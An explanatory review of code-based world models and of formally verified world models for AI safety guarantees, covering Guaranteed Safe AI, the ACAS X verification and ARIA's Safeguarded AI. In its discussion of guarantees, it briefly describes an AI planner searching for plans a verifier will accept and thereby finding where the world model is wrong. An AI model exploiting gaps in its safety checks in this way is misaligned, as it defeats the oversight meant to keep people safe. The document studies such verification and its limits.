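PoE-World combines the predictions of small programs by raising each program's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplying them together, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose one program gives a moving ball a 90% chance of continuing and a 10% chance of stopping, and another, for balls that touch a wall, gives 1% and 99%. If both weights are 1, the products for a ball touching a wall are 0.009 and 0.099, so the ball has a 92% chance of stopping. Raising the second program's weight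 to 2 makes this 99.9%. A program that often predicts wrongly gets a low weight, so it has little effect on the combined prediction. PoE-World learned usable models of the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from short demonstrations. OneLife, a related system from Khan and colleagues, gives each rule a condition for when it applies. It learned from a single unguided episode of a survival game and beat a strong baseline in 16 of 23 test scenarios.

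*CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) notes that both systems are restricted to categorical outcomes and have not been tested in complex random environments. CASSANDRA uses code only for what is certain, such as subtracting wages from the budget. Neural networks predict the random quantities, and a diagram specifies which of these influence which others. A language model proposes the first diagrams, then rates how plausible each version is as a search adjusts them to fit the data.

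In a simulated coffee shop, an agent set prices and ordered stock for 50 days. The researchers kept the planner the same and changed only how the world model linked the random quantities:

| Links between random quantities | Final budget |
|---|---|
| Diagram from the language model and data | 9,951 ± 820 |
| None, each quantity predicted separately | 4,853 ± 3,689 |
| Diagram from data alone | 1,670 ± 1,475 |
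| Chain in random order | 988 ± 698 |

The search found that satisfied customers bring in more customers on the same day, which the written description didn't mention. It also added a false link between the stocks of coffee and milk. The two models that had links but no prior knowledge to guide them did worse than all the others, including the one with no links. They had apparently fitted coincidences in the data, which misled the planner. CASSANDRA also predicted and planned better than earlier methods in a more complex theme-park simulator.

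### Passing every test and losing the game

The usual tests check a program on random play, but a planner doesn't play randomly. Aguilar Martín studied what happens when random play and planning lead to different situations, using a chess-like game on a 5×5 board in which a player wins by capturing the enemy general. Under an added rule, the player with more pieces wins if both generals survive for 100 moves. This rule decides about half of the games between competent players but only 2.5% of random games, because random players usually lose a general early.

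A program without the rule treats those games as draws. It can score perfectly on a test of 40 random games, and it is right about at least 98% of the states its planner visits. But Aguilar Martín found that a planner using the game without the rule scored 40.4% against an opponent with the full rules, counting draws as half a win, compared with 49.5% when both planners had the full rules. The comparison covered 4,800 games, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. The program gets few states wrong, but those states decide close games, so the errors have little effect on its average accuracy even though they lower the planner's score.

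If a rule affects a fraction $r$ of random games, the chance that $N$ random games all miss it is $(1-r)^N$. The expected harm is therefore

$$\text{harm} = c\,(1-r)^N$$

where $c$ is the loss in win rate when the program lacks the rule. With $r = 0.025$, 40 games miss the rule 36% of the time, 80 games 13% of the time, and 200 games less than 1% of the time. But 200 random games would almost always miss a rule that affects one game in 10,000, even if competent players relied on it constantly.

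That experiment used a hand-written version of the incomplete game so that the missing rule was the only difference. Aguilar Martín then had a small GPT-5.4 model write 20 programs from rules that omitted the piece count. Nine passed the test, and the rule had not affected any of the games in their samples. Those nine scored 34.5%, worse than the hand-written version, probably because they had other faults. When the language model received the complete rules, all 20 programs passed and scored 47.1%.

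The incomplete program still lacked the rule after 54 real examples of it in action and 12 rounds of correction. When the larger GPT-5.4 model tried to fit artificial examples, built from positions that could not occur in a real game, its accuracy fell to 0.4%. When the written description included the rule, the model coded it correctly at the first attempt. Aguilar Martín concludes that the language models were translating rules into code rather than inferring them. He tested two models on one game and leaves open whether this is true more generally.

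Better tests can find such errors with little extra effort. In another game, which Aguilar Martín designed so that the tests would miss errors, a wrong function for guessing hidden information passed all 8,156 checks and then lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with one played by a competent planner exposed the fault. This fix needs a planner that already plays well with the true rules, which is easy to arrange for a known game but not for an unfamiliar world.

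### Wrong constants and missing mechanisms

A program can be wrong because its constants are off or because it lacks a mechanism, and fitting to data can correct only the constants. *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) handles mechanisms and constants separately. A language model writes six programs with different mechanisms, each with at most 12 adjustable constants. An ordinary numerical method then fits the constants to recorded movements, and the system keeps the program with the lowest error over five steps on data not used for fitting.

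One of their tasks is to move the tip of an arm with two links to a target. If the links have lengths $l_1$ and $l_2$ and the joints have angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the tip is at

$$x = l_1\cos\theta_1 + l_2\cos(\theta_1+\theta_2), \qquad y = l_1\sin\theta_1 + l_2\sin(\theta_1+\theta_2)$$

Six earlier methods for writing code world models, including WorldCoder and PoE-World, missed this. None of their programs that loaded used a sine or cosine. The programs treated the tip as a free point and added a fixed amount to its position for each action, which can't predict its movement accurately whatever constants are chosen. Suppose both links are 0.12 metres long and the arm points straight to the right. A quarter turn at the shoulder moves the tip 0.24 metres left and 0.24 up. A further quarter turn moves it 0.24 left and 0.24 down. A program that adds a fixed amount per turn predicts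 the same movement both times, and the best fixed amount over a full circle is zero. In the experiment, fitting shrank one such program's response almost to zero.

When Qwen3.5 proposed the correct equations, fitting recovered the link lengths to within 3%, and the arm reached its target in 83.6% of trials. Qwen3-Coder never proposed them and scored 16.4%, the same as a program that always predicts no change. Bai and Xiong then had Qwen3-Coder list 24 general mechanisms from mechanics and robotics before giving it any task. With this list in its instructions, it proposed the correct equations and scored 84.4%. The model already had the necessary knowledge but hadn't used it when given only the task data.

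Pushing a T-shaped block to a target position was harder. A single round of proposals succeeded only 12.8% of the time on average, even with the better language model. Bai and Xiong added a revision stage in which the model writes general routines for contact between objects and debugs them on simple artificial scenes. The first routines treated the block as a circle. A routine that passed seven physics tests raised success to 53.1%, but it still rotated the block about the wrong point and ignored some pushes. After the researchers added a test for each bug, the corrected routine reached 83.1%. Success rose to 92.3% once the program also described how the pusher responds to commands, compared with 96.8% when planning with the true simulator. The language model wrote all the physics code, but people supplied some of the knowledge by deciding what to test.

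Small errors in rare situations also affected scores here. Two runs on the arm task produced the same equations with nearly identical constants, but only one program limited how far the elbow could bend. Removing the limit from that program lowered its score to 82.8%, and adding it to the other program raised that one's score to the maximum. The elbow rarely reached its limit in the recordings, so the limit hardly affected the error on held-back data.

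The right mechanism is also of little use if the data contain too few examples of it. In a task with two rooms, only 21 of 892 recorded movements touched the wall between them. A correct routine for walls therefore ended up with the wrong constants, and the planner kept planning paths through the wall.

### Puzzle games without written rules

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests whether an agent can work out the rules of puzzle games that come without instructions. The agent has to discover both the goal and what each action does. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number people needed the first time they played. In March 2026, leading AI systems scored below 1%.

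In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had a coding agent maintain a Python simulator of each game. The agent had to check the simulator against everything it had seen, simplify it regularly and use it to plan. With GPT-5.5, the agent scored 58% on the 25 public games and fully solved 15 of them.

That agent combined several ideas, so the result didn't show which of them helped. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions. One only had to describe the game in words. The others had to maintain a program, then also simplify it, and then also make it reproduce every recorded screen exactly. These are the scores in percent:

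| Model and reasoning effort | Description in words | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Writing a program did not reliably help by itself, and with GPT-5.5 it lowered the score. Checking the program gave the best result every time, but used about two to three times as many tokens as describing the world model in words. A better language model or more reasoning usually made a bigger difference than the form of the world model. Each version played each game only once, so differences of a few points could be chance. All four versions could also write short programs at any time, so the comparison tests only the effect of keeping a permanent simulator.

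With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the version with words and the version with a checked program both completed all 183 levels. The version with words scored 96.0% and used 41% fewer actions than people, while the version with a program scored 98.8% and used 55% fewer. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games were public, so some of them may have been in its training data, and nobody has yet run these agents on the benchmark's private games.

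These agents inferred rules from observation, which Aguilar Martín's language models failed to do. The agents could choose their own experiments and often worked on one game for several hours, whereas his models received a fixed set of examples and a few rounds of correction. His negative result may depend as much on his procedure as on the language models.

### Where learned simulators are more faithful

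Learned models still reproduce some worlds better than programs do. In *PatchWorld*, Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the two in seven text environments, including a maze, a web shop and household tasks. The world model has to predict the text that the environment returns after each action. The researchers scored predictions from 0 to 1 by how well their words matched the real text. They then let an agent use each model to look one step ahead before acting.

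| World model | Match with real text | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.4% |
| Word2World, a network trained on the data | 0.85 | 63.5% |
| General language model | 0.64 | 75.7% |
| WorldCoder | 0.63 | 64.4% |
| PoE-World | 0.63 | 69.3% |
| PatchWorld | 0.57 | 76.4% |
| PatchWorld with stored text | 0.69 | 72.9% |

Word2World predicted the text far better than any program, yet agents did worse with it than with no world model. Much of the text in these environments is the same whatever the agent does, so a model can get a shop page's headings and product codes right and still be wrong about which button leads to the right product. PatchWorld's programs track facts such as what a container holds, which helps to tell good actions from bad ones even when the predicted wording is wrong. Adding a table of exact phrases from the training data to PatchWorld made its predictions match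 the text better, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

PatchWorld's advantage is small, however. Its whole lead over the agent without a world model comes from the maze, where it completed every task instead of 83%. On the household tasks in AlfWorld, it lowered the success rate from 17.5% to 6%. Its clearer benefit is that its programs look ahead without using any tokens, whereas a general language model used about 64,000 per task to do so.

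Fine-tuned language models do especially well in text worlds with a regular structure. Li and colleagues describe a study in which these models predicted the complete next state with about 99% accuracy in two such worlds. This is evidence against using programs to model such worlds if the purpose is to reproduce the environment.

On tasks with camera images, the comparison depends on the physics. Bai and Xiong compared VisualPatchWorld with LeWM, a network that learns to predict images in a compressed form. Both had only images to learn from, although VisualPatchWorld used separate vision tools to find the objects. These are the percentages of successful trials:

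| Task | LeWM | VisualPatchWorld | True simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving between two rooms | 87 | 95 | 100 |
| Reaching with an arm | 86 | 100 | 100 |
| Moving a cube | 74 | 80 | 88 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 96 | 76 | 97 |

The program does best on the arm, whose motion a short equation describes exactly, while the network does best on the T-shaped block, where the outcome depends on which part the pusher touches. The two systems used different planners, which may explain some of the differences.

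A program also can't easily describe a scene's textures, shadows and small movements. In *Code World Model*, Chen, Lin and Zhang (2026) therefore combine code with a video generator. The code tracks what exists, where it is and what has happened, and produces a crude animation that the generator turns into realistic video. If a player kills a city's ruler and returns much later, the code still has a record of the death, whereas a video model alone might have lost it. So far the researchers have shown only that a prototype follows the crude animation in simple scenes, and they have not measured its accuracy over long periods.

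Programs that are too inaccurate for planning can still help a network learn. In *ProDVI*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write rough simulators of walking robots and used them to train part of an agent's network before it had any real experience. This pretraining raised the average score on five tasks by 38% after 250,000 steps of real training, and by 14% after a million. The network could also unlearn the simulators' mistakes, which would have remained in a fixed program.

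### Programs for open questions and for science

In all these tests, someone had already decided what the world consisted of, but an open question about everyday life doesn't come with a list of variables. Wong and colleagues (2025) have a language model choose the relevant variables and write a small probabilistic program for each new question. For a story about a tug-of-war, the program might include each player's strength and tiredness, and the language model can add an injury if the story mentions one. Standard inference methods then compute the answer.

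This avoids Cyc's problem of having to write down all of common sense in advance. On a set of sports stories, the programs matched people's judgments better than the same language model answering directly. But people's guesses about who will win can be wrong, so matching them doesn't show that the programs are accurate. A program written for one question also gets little testing, because there is usually no record of past cases to check it against.

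In 2025, Google researchers described a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a scientific program and a search concentrates on the versions with the best scores. In forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States, 14 of its programs beat the official ensemble of expert teams' forecasts. Many of them combined ideas from existing models. The test used past data, where researchers can try many programs and keep the best, so some of the advantage could disappear in live forecasting.

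Xia's river model CaRT+, which AI agents helped build, is stronger evidence that this approach can produce good equations, because it also did well on rivers that weren't used to develop it.

### Whether people can check the programs

One argument for code world models is that people can read them, which is realistic for small programs. The arm program from VisualPatchWorld is about 20 lines long, and anyone who knows trigonometry can see whether it computes the position of the tip correctly. Aguilar Martín read the generated programs to check whether they included the rule about counting pieces. But he knew which rule to look for, and a reader who didn't know the game could easily have failed to notice that it was missing.

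The elbow limit would be just as easy to overlook, since the two arm programs differed by little more than one line. Missing rules are harder to spot in longer programs, and a language model can rewrite a simulator faster than a person can review the changes. These studies evaluated the programs mainly by running them, so the results don't show how many errors an independent reader would catch. Researchers could measure this by removing known rules from programs of different lengths and counting how many of the gaps experts find in a fixed time.

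Some features of these experiments could make the code easier to read. Rodionov's agents had to replace special cases with general rules, which should leave less code to read. If an agent couldn't explain a detail on the screen, it could override it by hand, but the checking program then printed a warning. A reviewer could start with those warnings, although they cover only discrepancies that the agent has already seen.

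## Formally specified world models for safety guarantees

Guaranteed Safe AI, the family of approaches that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, uses a world model to prove that an AI system is safe, so the model has to meet a higher standard than one used for a forecast or a game. If the model lacks a rule, every step of the proof can be correct and the system can still cause harm. When a robot arm's model lacks a rule, some of the arm's trials fail and its engineers find out.

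The approach has three components. The world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, such as that a car's chance of hitting someone on a trip must stay below one in a billion. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model. Ideally it produces a proof that a short, simple program can check. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker results, including an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches the right answer as the computation runs longer.

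Without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs. It could prove that a medical chatbot never recommends more than 50 milligrams of a drug, but not that its advice never harms a patient, because harm depends on the patient's body. The world model needs to cover only what matters to the specification, so a model for proving that trains can't collide can leave out ticket prices.

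### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that people can't read |
| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that humans wrote |
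| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly drafted with machine learning, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification holds in every possible world |

An example of Level 5 is a proof that a sorting program always returns its list in order, since the proof doesn't depend on anything outside the computer. One system can also combine levels, for example by using a very rigorous model of its sensors and a less rigorous one of the people around it.

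The ranking doesn't directly measure how much of a model people write by hand. An expert could write a Level 3 model or audit one that an AI system drafted. Dalrymple and colleagues place successful hand-written models at Level 4 or 5, which seems too high because, by their definitions, a model that experts have checked but not derived from physics fits Level 3 better.

They think engineers can write adequate models by hand where the surroundings are known or controllable, and cite work on controllers for aeroplanes and self-driving cars. They concede that this may fail for human users, the world economy and sensitive ecosystems, and suggest machine learning for those cases, including language models that write probabilistic programs. They expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main problems with such programs.

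### Why a guarantee needs a different kind of accuracy

A safety guarantee needs a model that includes everything that could happen and would matter for safety, whereas a good forecast only has to be close to what happens most of the time. The model behind a guarantee can also allow many things that never happen. Researchers call such a model an overapproximation.

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its brakes slow it by between 4 and 8 metres per second squared, depending on the road and the tyres. Its stopping distance is

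$$d = \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where $v$ is the speed and $b$ the braking rate. The car therefore stops within 25 to 50 metres. A forecaster who assumes a typical rate of 6 would predict 33 metres and would often be nearly right, but a car that kept only 33 metres clear would crash whenever its brakes performed at the lower end of the range. To guarantee a stop, the car has to keep 50 metres clear.

On a wet road the rate might fall to 2. If the model allows for this, the car has to keep 100 metres clear. The wider model is safer to trust because it remains true in more conditions, but it is less useful. With cars 5 metres long, a lane could carry about 1,300 cars an hour at gaps of 50 metres and fewer than 700 at gaps of 100. If ice reduces the rate to 1, the car needs 200 metres, so even the wider guarantee fails.

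Average error is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can support a guarantee. The river model that predicted flow very well while losing 15% of its water would be useless for proving that a reservoir can't run dry. A crude model that put each day's inflow between zero and the largest possible flood could support a proof, though it would forecast terribly.

### Sound abstraction

Engineers can sometimes prove that a simple model is wide enough by comparing it with a more detailed one. Let $x$ be a state of the detailed model and $a(x)$ the set of simple states that represent it. Leaving probabilities aside, the simple model is a sound abstraction if it meets this condition:

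$$\text{if } x \to x' \text{ and } s \in a(x), \text{ then } s \to s' \text{ for some } s' \in a(x')$$

The arrows mean "can change into". The simple model must have a matching move for every move the detailed system can make, so if the simple model can never reach a crash, the detailed system can't either.

For example, a simple model might divide a road into 10-metre segments and record only which segment a car is in. The car can move forward up to 12 metres each second. If it starts at 30 metres it can reach 42, and if it starts at 39 it can reach 51. Both starting points lie in the same segment, so the model has to let the car advance up to two segments a second.

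This makes the model sound, but the extra width accumulates. After ten seconds the simple car may be 20 segments ahead, or about 200 metres, while the real car has covered at most 120. A verifier using this model might reject a safe controller. Smaller segments would reduce the problem, but the verifier would have more states to check.

A proof of soundness also only relates one model to a more detailed one, which may itself be wrong. Level 4 is meant to avoid this problem by starting from the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current theories are completely accurate within certain limits, so a specification could require the system to stay within those limits. They expect the computation to be immense, and would reduce it by building the model in layers, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms.

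Even perfect physics would not be enough to predict whether a molecule is toxic. Toxicity depends on what human cells are like, which somebody has to measure because it can't be deduced from physical laws alone.

### People as a set of possibilities

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can model human behaviour in a way that is both readable and highly accurate. Research on choices between gambles gives them some support, since even the best network mispredicted the majority's choice on about 15% of problems. They suggest using nondeterminism instead, where the model lists things a person might do, without giving them probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for every one.

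Suppose a pedestrian is 3 metres from a car's path and the car will get there in 2 seconds. If the model lets people walk in any direction at up to 1.4 metres per second, the pedestrian can cover only 2.8 metres, and the car may keep its speed. If the model also lets people run at 5 metres per second, the car has to slow down for anyone within 10 metres of its path. The modeller needs only a limit on how fast people move, not a theory of why they cross roads. But a car using the second model would make very little progress on a busy street.

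The same applies to an epidemic. If weekly cases might fall but might also grow to 2.8 times their current level within four weeks, a hospital that wants to guarantee every patient a bed has to plan for the growth. If it also allows for a more infectious variant, it may need more beds than it can afford.

Nondeterminism therefore lets a modeller avoid false claims about people, but it weakens the conclusions. This works when a physical limit, such as running speed, rules out most of the danger. In an economy, where millions of people may change what they buy, sell or believe, a set of possible behaviours wide enough to be safe might leave almost no policy that a verifier could approve.

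### How likely the model is to be wrong

A guarantee can also allow for some chance that the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. If a proof covers $n$ steps and the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ per step, the specification should hold in the real world with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

If the chance of error per step, $\epsilon$, is 0.001, confidence falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. Keeping it at 99% over 1,000 steps requires an $\epsilon$ of about 0.00001. If each step is a second, 1,000 steps last less than 17 minutes, and keeping 99% confidence for a year would require an $\epsilon$ of about 3 in 10 billion.

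The formula holds if $\epsilon$ limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If $\epsilon$ only limits each step's overall chance of error, the errors might never coincide, and the guaranteed confidence is $1 - n\epsilon$, which is zero for the larger $\epsilon$ and still about 99% for the smaller one. The bound can be far too pessimistic. For example, if the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of omitting some process altogether and is perfect if it doesn't, confidence stays at 99.9% however many steps the proof covers.

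It is hard to see how anyone could know $\epsilon$. If a model makes no errors in $N$ independent tests, a tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about $3/N$. Showing that the rate is below 0.00001 would therefore take about 300,000 independent, error-free tests in conditions like those of actual use. Successive seconds of one car journey would not count as separate tests, because they are far from independent.

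Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same problem in their case against relying on tests of AI systems. They say that a million miles of driving without intervention suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles, but that the rate could rise above this if other drivers became more aggressive around autonomous cars. (A car with a failure rate of one in a million miles would have a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure, so the evidence is weak even if other drivers don't change.) An estimate of $\epsilon$ also assumes that conditions stay as they were during testing. The proof removes the need to test each of the AI system's responses, but people still have to test the world model.

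That may still be an improvement, because one tested model of a road can serve many different controllers. But a capable planner can raise a model's error rate above its level in testing. In Aguilar Martín's board game, the missing rule hardly mattered in random play but decided many games between competent players. An AI system that searches for plans the verifier will accept might likewise find the situations where the model is wrong.

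Dalrymple and colleagues also propose monitoring the system while it runs. If observations contradict the model, a backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. They suggest limiting each guarantee to a short period, after which someone has to verify the system again. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.001, a ten-step guarantee holds with 99% confidence. Over a hundred such periods in a row, that confidence falls to 37%, unless the monitoring catches errors before they do harm or people correct the model between periods.

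### Checking ACAS X against a flight model

ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, shows how this works in practice. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it to replace the older TCAS. It tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. It looks up its advice in a huge table of scores. Its designers computed the table with a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, weighing the risk of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts.

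Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked that table against a separate world model that they wrote by hand. Its core is three equations of motion:

$$r' = -r_v, \qquad h' = -v, \qquad v' = a$$

Here $r$ is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, $r_v$ is the speed at which that distance shrinks, $h$ is the other aircraft's height above the pilot's own, $v$ is the pilot's vertical speed relative to the other aircraft, and $a$ is the pilot's vertical acceleration. The specification requires that the two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time.

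Suppose two aircraft fly toward each other at the same height, closing at 800 feet per second, and one pilot receives an ACAS X advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The model assumes the pilot accelerates at a quarter of gravity or more. If the pilot reacts at once, the aircraft gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds, so the advisory is safe only if the two aircraft are at least 4,900 feet apart. If the pilot flies level for 5 seconds before reacting, the required separation rises to about 8,900 feet. The full model is more conservative because it also allows for the pilot accelerating in the wrong direction during the delay.

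From these equations, Jeannin and colleagues derived formulas for the situations in which each piece of advice is safe, and proved them correct with a theorem prover. The model covers every climb at least as steep as the advice requires, so the pilot doesn't have to follow one exact path. The formulas keep quantities such as the reaction time as symbols, so the researchers could check other values without a new proof.

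They then compared the formulas with ACAS X's advice at all 648.6 billion points in its table. Assuming a delay of 3 seconds, they found 15.2 billion points, or 2.3%, where the advice failed the check and different advice would have passed. The other 97.7% are not all safe, because they include points where no available advice would pass. These are percentages of table entries rather than flights, so they are not accident rates.

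In one of these cases, a climbing aircraft would have climbed safely past a descending one, but ACAS X told its pilot not to climb, and levelling off put the two aircraft on a collision course. The researchers traced this mainly to a poor estimate of horizontal timing in the table, which the designers then set out to improve. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) reports that the ACAS X team had also found a fault of this kind through simulation. The formulas from the proof, however, made it possible to check the whole table systematically.

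Many of the other cases were false alarms. The 2015 model assumed that the pilot would follow the same advice forever, but ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. Allowing for a later correction reduced the number of failures from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. The first model was sound but described the system too broadly, and the added detail removed most of the false alarms.

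### What the flight model assumed

The proof covers fewer situations than ACAS X encounters in flight. The model assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, straight horizontal paths, and a constant vertical speed for the other aircraft. The comparison also covered only the points stored in the table. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between these points, where the best advice can differ from the advice at every surrounding point. For this reason, Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification.

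*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) drops the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight and treats the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may make the worst possible moves, perhaps out of confusion. The proof still depends on a limit on how sharply that aircraft can manoeuvre, because nobody can guarantee an escape from an aircraft that is more agile in every way. The conclusion is also weaker in one respect, because it shows that a safe manoeuvre exists but leaves the pilot to choose it, whereas the earlier proof covered every response that complied with the advice.

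All this work assumes that pilots follow the advice, but evidence suggests they often don't. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, used European radar recordings to study responses to the older TCAS. Their article *What's Going On Up There?* reports that pilots followed only 38% of the advisories, and that in 58% of cases they either failed to respond suitably or flew the opposite way. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the alert, but pilots were still flying almost a third of the advisories incorrectly. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), puts the share of pilots who manoeuvred in the opposite direction at 34%.

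These figures don't show how often pilots were in danger. According to FlightGlobal, Eurocontrol, which ran the study, said it was not well placed to determine whether incorrect responses had made flying less safe, although some had left the aircraft much closer together. Pilots may also respond differently to ACAS X. But in the flight model, pilots comply within 5 seconds, and many real pilots evidently took longer or never complied.

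Widening the model to let pilots ignore the advice or do the opposite wouldn't solve this. The possible flight paths would then be the same whatever ACAS X told them, and a verifier would have no grounds for preferring one piece of advice to another. The guarantee is useful only because it assumes that pilots follow the advice, which is often false. Training pilots or letting the autopilot follow the advice could make that assumption more accurate, which better equations of motion can't do.

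### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to make such guarantees practical for AI through a £59 million programme. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan for a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within proven limits. Advanced AI would help experts write a mathematical model of a particular application, search for proofs about it, and train a controller that is easy to verify. Teams of people would audit the mathematical model. The programme aimed to demonstrate this in at least one field, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain.

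The plan relied less on hand-written structure than its emphasis on formal models might suggest. Dalrymple argued that people can't fix the modelling language in advance, and quoted Sutton's warning that the outside world is endlessly complex. The programme would therefore supply a framework for describing many kinds of system, not a list of what the world contains. Differential equations are one such framework, because they determine how a modeller describes change but not which things change.

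Dalrymple also limited the method's first applications to systems that are "known in principle", meaning that scientists broadly agree on how they work and can measure them well enough. The systems also had to be predictable, without extreme sensitivity to starting conditions. These criteria exclude many of the systems for which hand-written models are least accurate. But the list of possible applications included epidemics and weather, which seem to meet the criteria only over short periods or for limited questions.

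In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the competition to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the leading AI models had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would probably arrive without it. The programme would instead build better tools for those models to use. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

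In May 2026, the new programme director, Ammann, published a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. It moves the £18 million meant for machine learning to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. It does not commit to a single modelling language, because that would limit the applications too early. Researchers should be able to combine differential equations, random processes and other kinds of model on a common foundation. The first applications are in cybersecurity, with energy, transport and medical devices to follow as the tools improve. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

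ARIA says it turned to software partly because AI is changing society sooner than it had expected, so it wants results sooner, and feedback comes faster in information technology than in physical infrastructure. Another reason is that AI makes cyberattacks easier, so defences are more urgent. Ammann points to an earlier US defence project in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter. Proofs for large systems used to take too much work, but AI could change that. Ammann adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

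### Whether software is easier to model exactly

People can probably write more accurate world models for software, though that is not one of these reasons. People define what each instruction in a programming language does, so a model of a program can follow the definition exactly, as a chess program can follow the rules of chess. Nobody designed rivers, so a model of a river has no such definition to follow and has to approximate.

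Software also makes it easier to allow for the worst case. Suppose a firewall should pass only messages with a valid signature from an approved sender. The verifier can assume an attacker may send any string of bits at any time, and the proof can still succeed because the firewall can discard whatever it doesn't recognise. An aircraft has no equally safe default because it can't stop in the air, so Cleaveland and colleagues had to limit what the other aircraft could do.

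Dalrymple and colleagues give an example in which an AI system translates a program from one language to another. The world model consists only of restrictions on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can and can't do. People could write both by hand, but the description of the attacker is a theory about people and could be wrong, for instance if it leaves out the possibility that someone persuades an employee to hand over a signing key.

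Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the models had left out. A correct firewall also doesn't guarantee a safe power grid, because an authorised operator can still send a harmful command. Software is a good place to show that the method works, but success there would be little evidence that people can write adequate models of hospitals or markets.

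Under Ammann's plans for scientific models, verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness in fields such as epidemiology, ecology and economics, where causes are uncertain. A proof might then show that a model's parts don't contradict one another, which would be useful to scientists but wouldn't show that the model is true.

As AI systems take over finding proofs, more of the remaining risk lies in the specifications and assumptions. Ammann therefore wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases. World models that language models write as programs have the same problem.

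### The argument that the world is too complex

Critics doubt that the method can address the most serious risks. In the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof applies to the symbols in a model, not to the physical world. For a threat such as a dangerous molecule, Dickson thinks nobody could model the human body, or measure its starting state, in enough detail to support a strong guarantee.

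Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this, acknowledging that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic. One response is to prove something narrower, and they suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably can't produce certain known pathogens. Such a proof needs a model of the machine and a list of forbidden sequences, but no model of the body. It doesn't protect against dangerous sequences that aren't on the list.

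Proponents of formally specified world models have three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty, so a guarantee becomes weaker as the model becomes less reliable. This answers the charge of false confidence well, but the guarantee may then be too weak to use, as the calculations with $\epsilon$ show.

They also argue that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate enough world models must be possible. But acting successfully can take much less knowledge than proving safety. A dangerous system needs only one plan that works, which it can correct along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might choose. MuZero played chess at the highest level with a learned model that nobody could read or use to prove anything about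 the board. A dangerous system's world model might be equally useless for verification.

Their last reply is that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and an explicit model at least makes those beliefs visible. That is an advantage, since critics can dispute an assumption that pilots react within 5 seconds only if someone has written it down. They also suggest that if no world model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nothing can ensure it. This may be right if "ensure" means "prove". But people can reduce risk by limiting what a system can access, testing it and monitoring it, even if they can't calculate how much risk remains.

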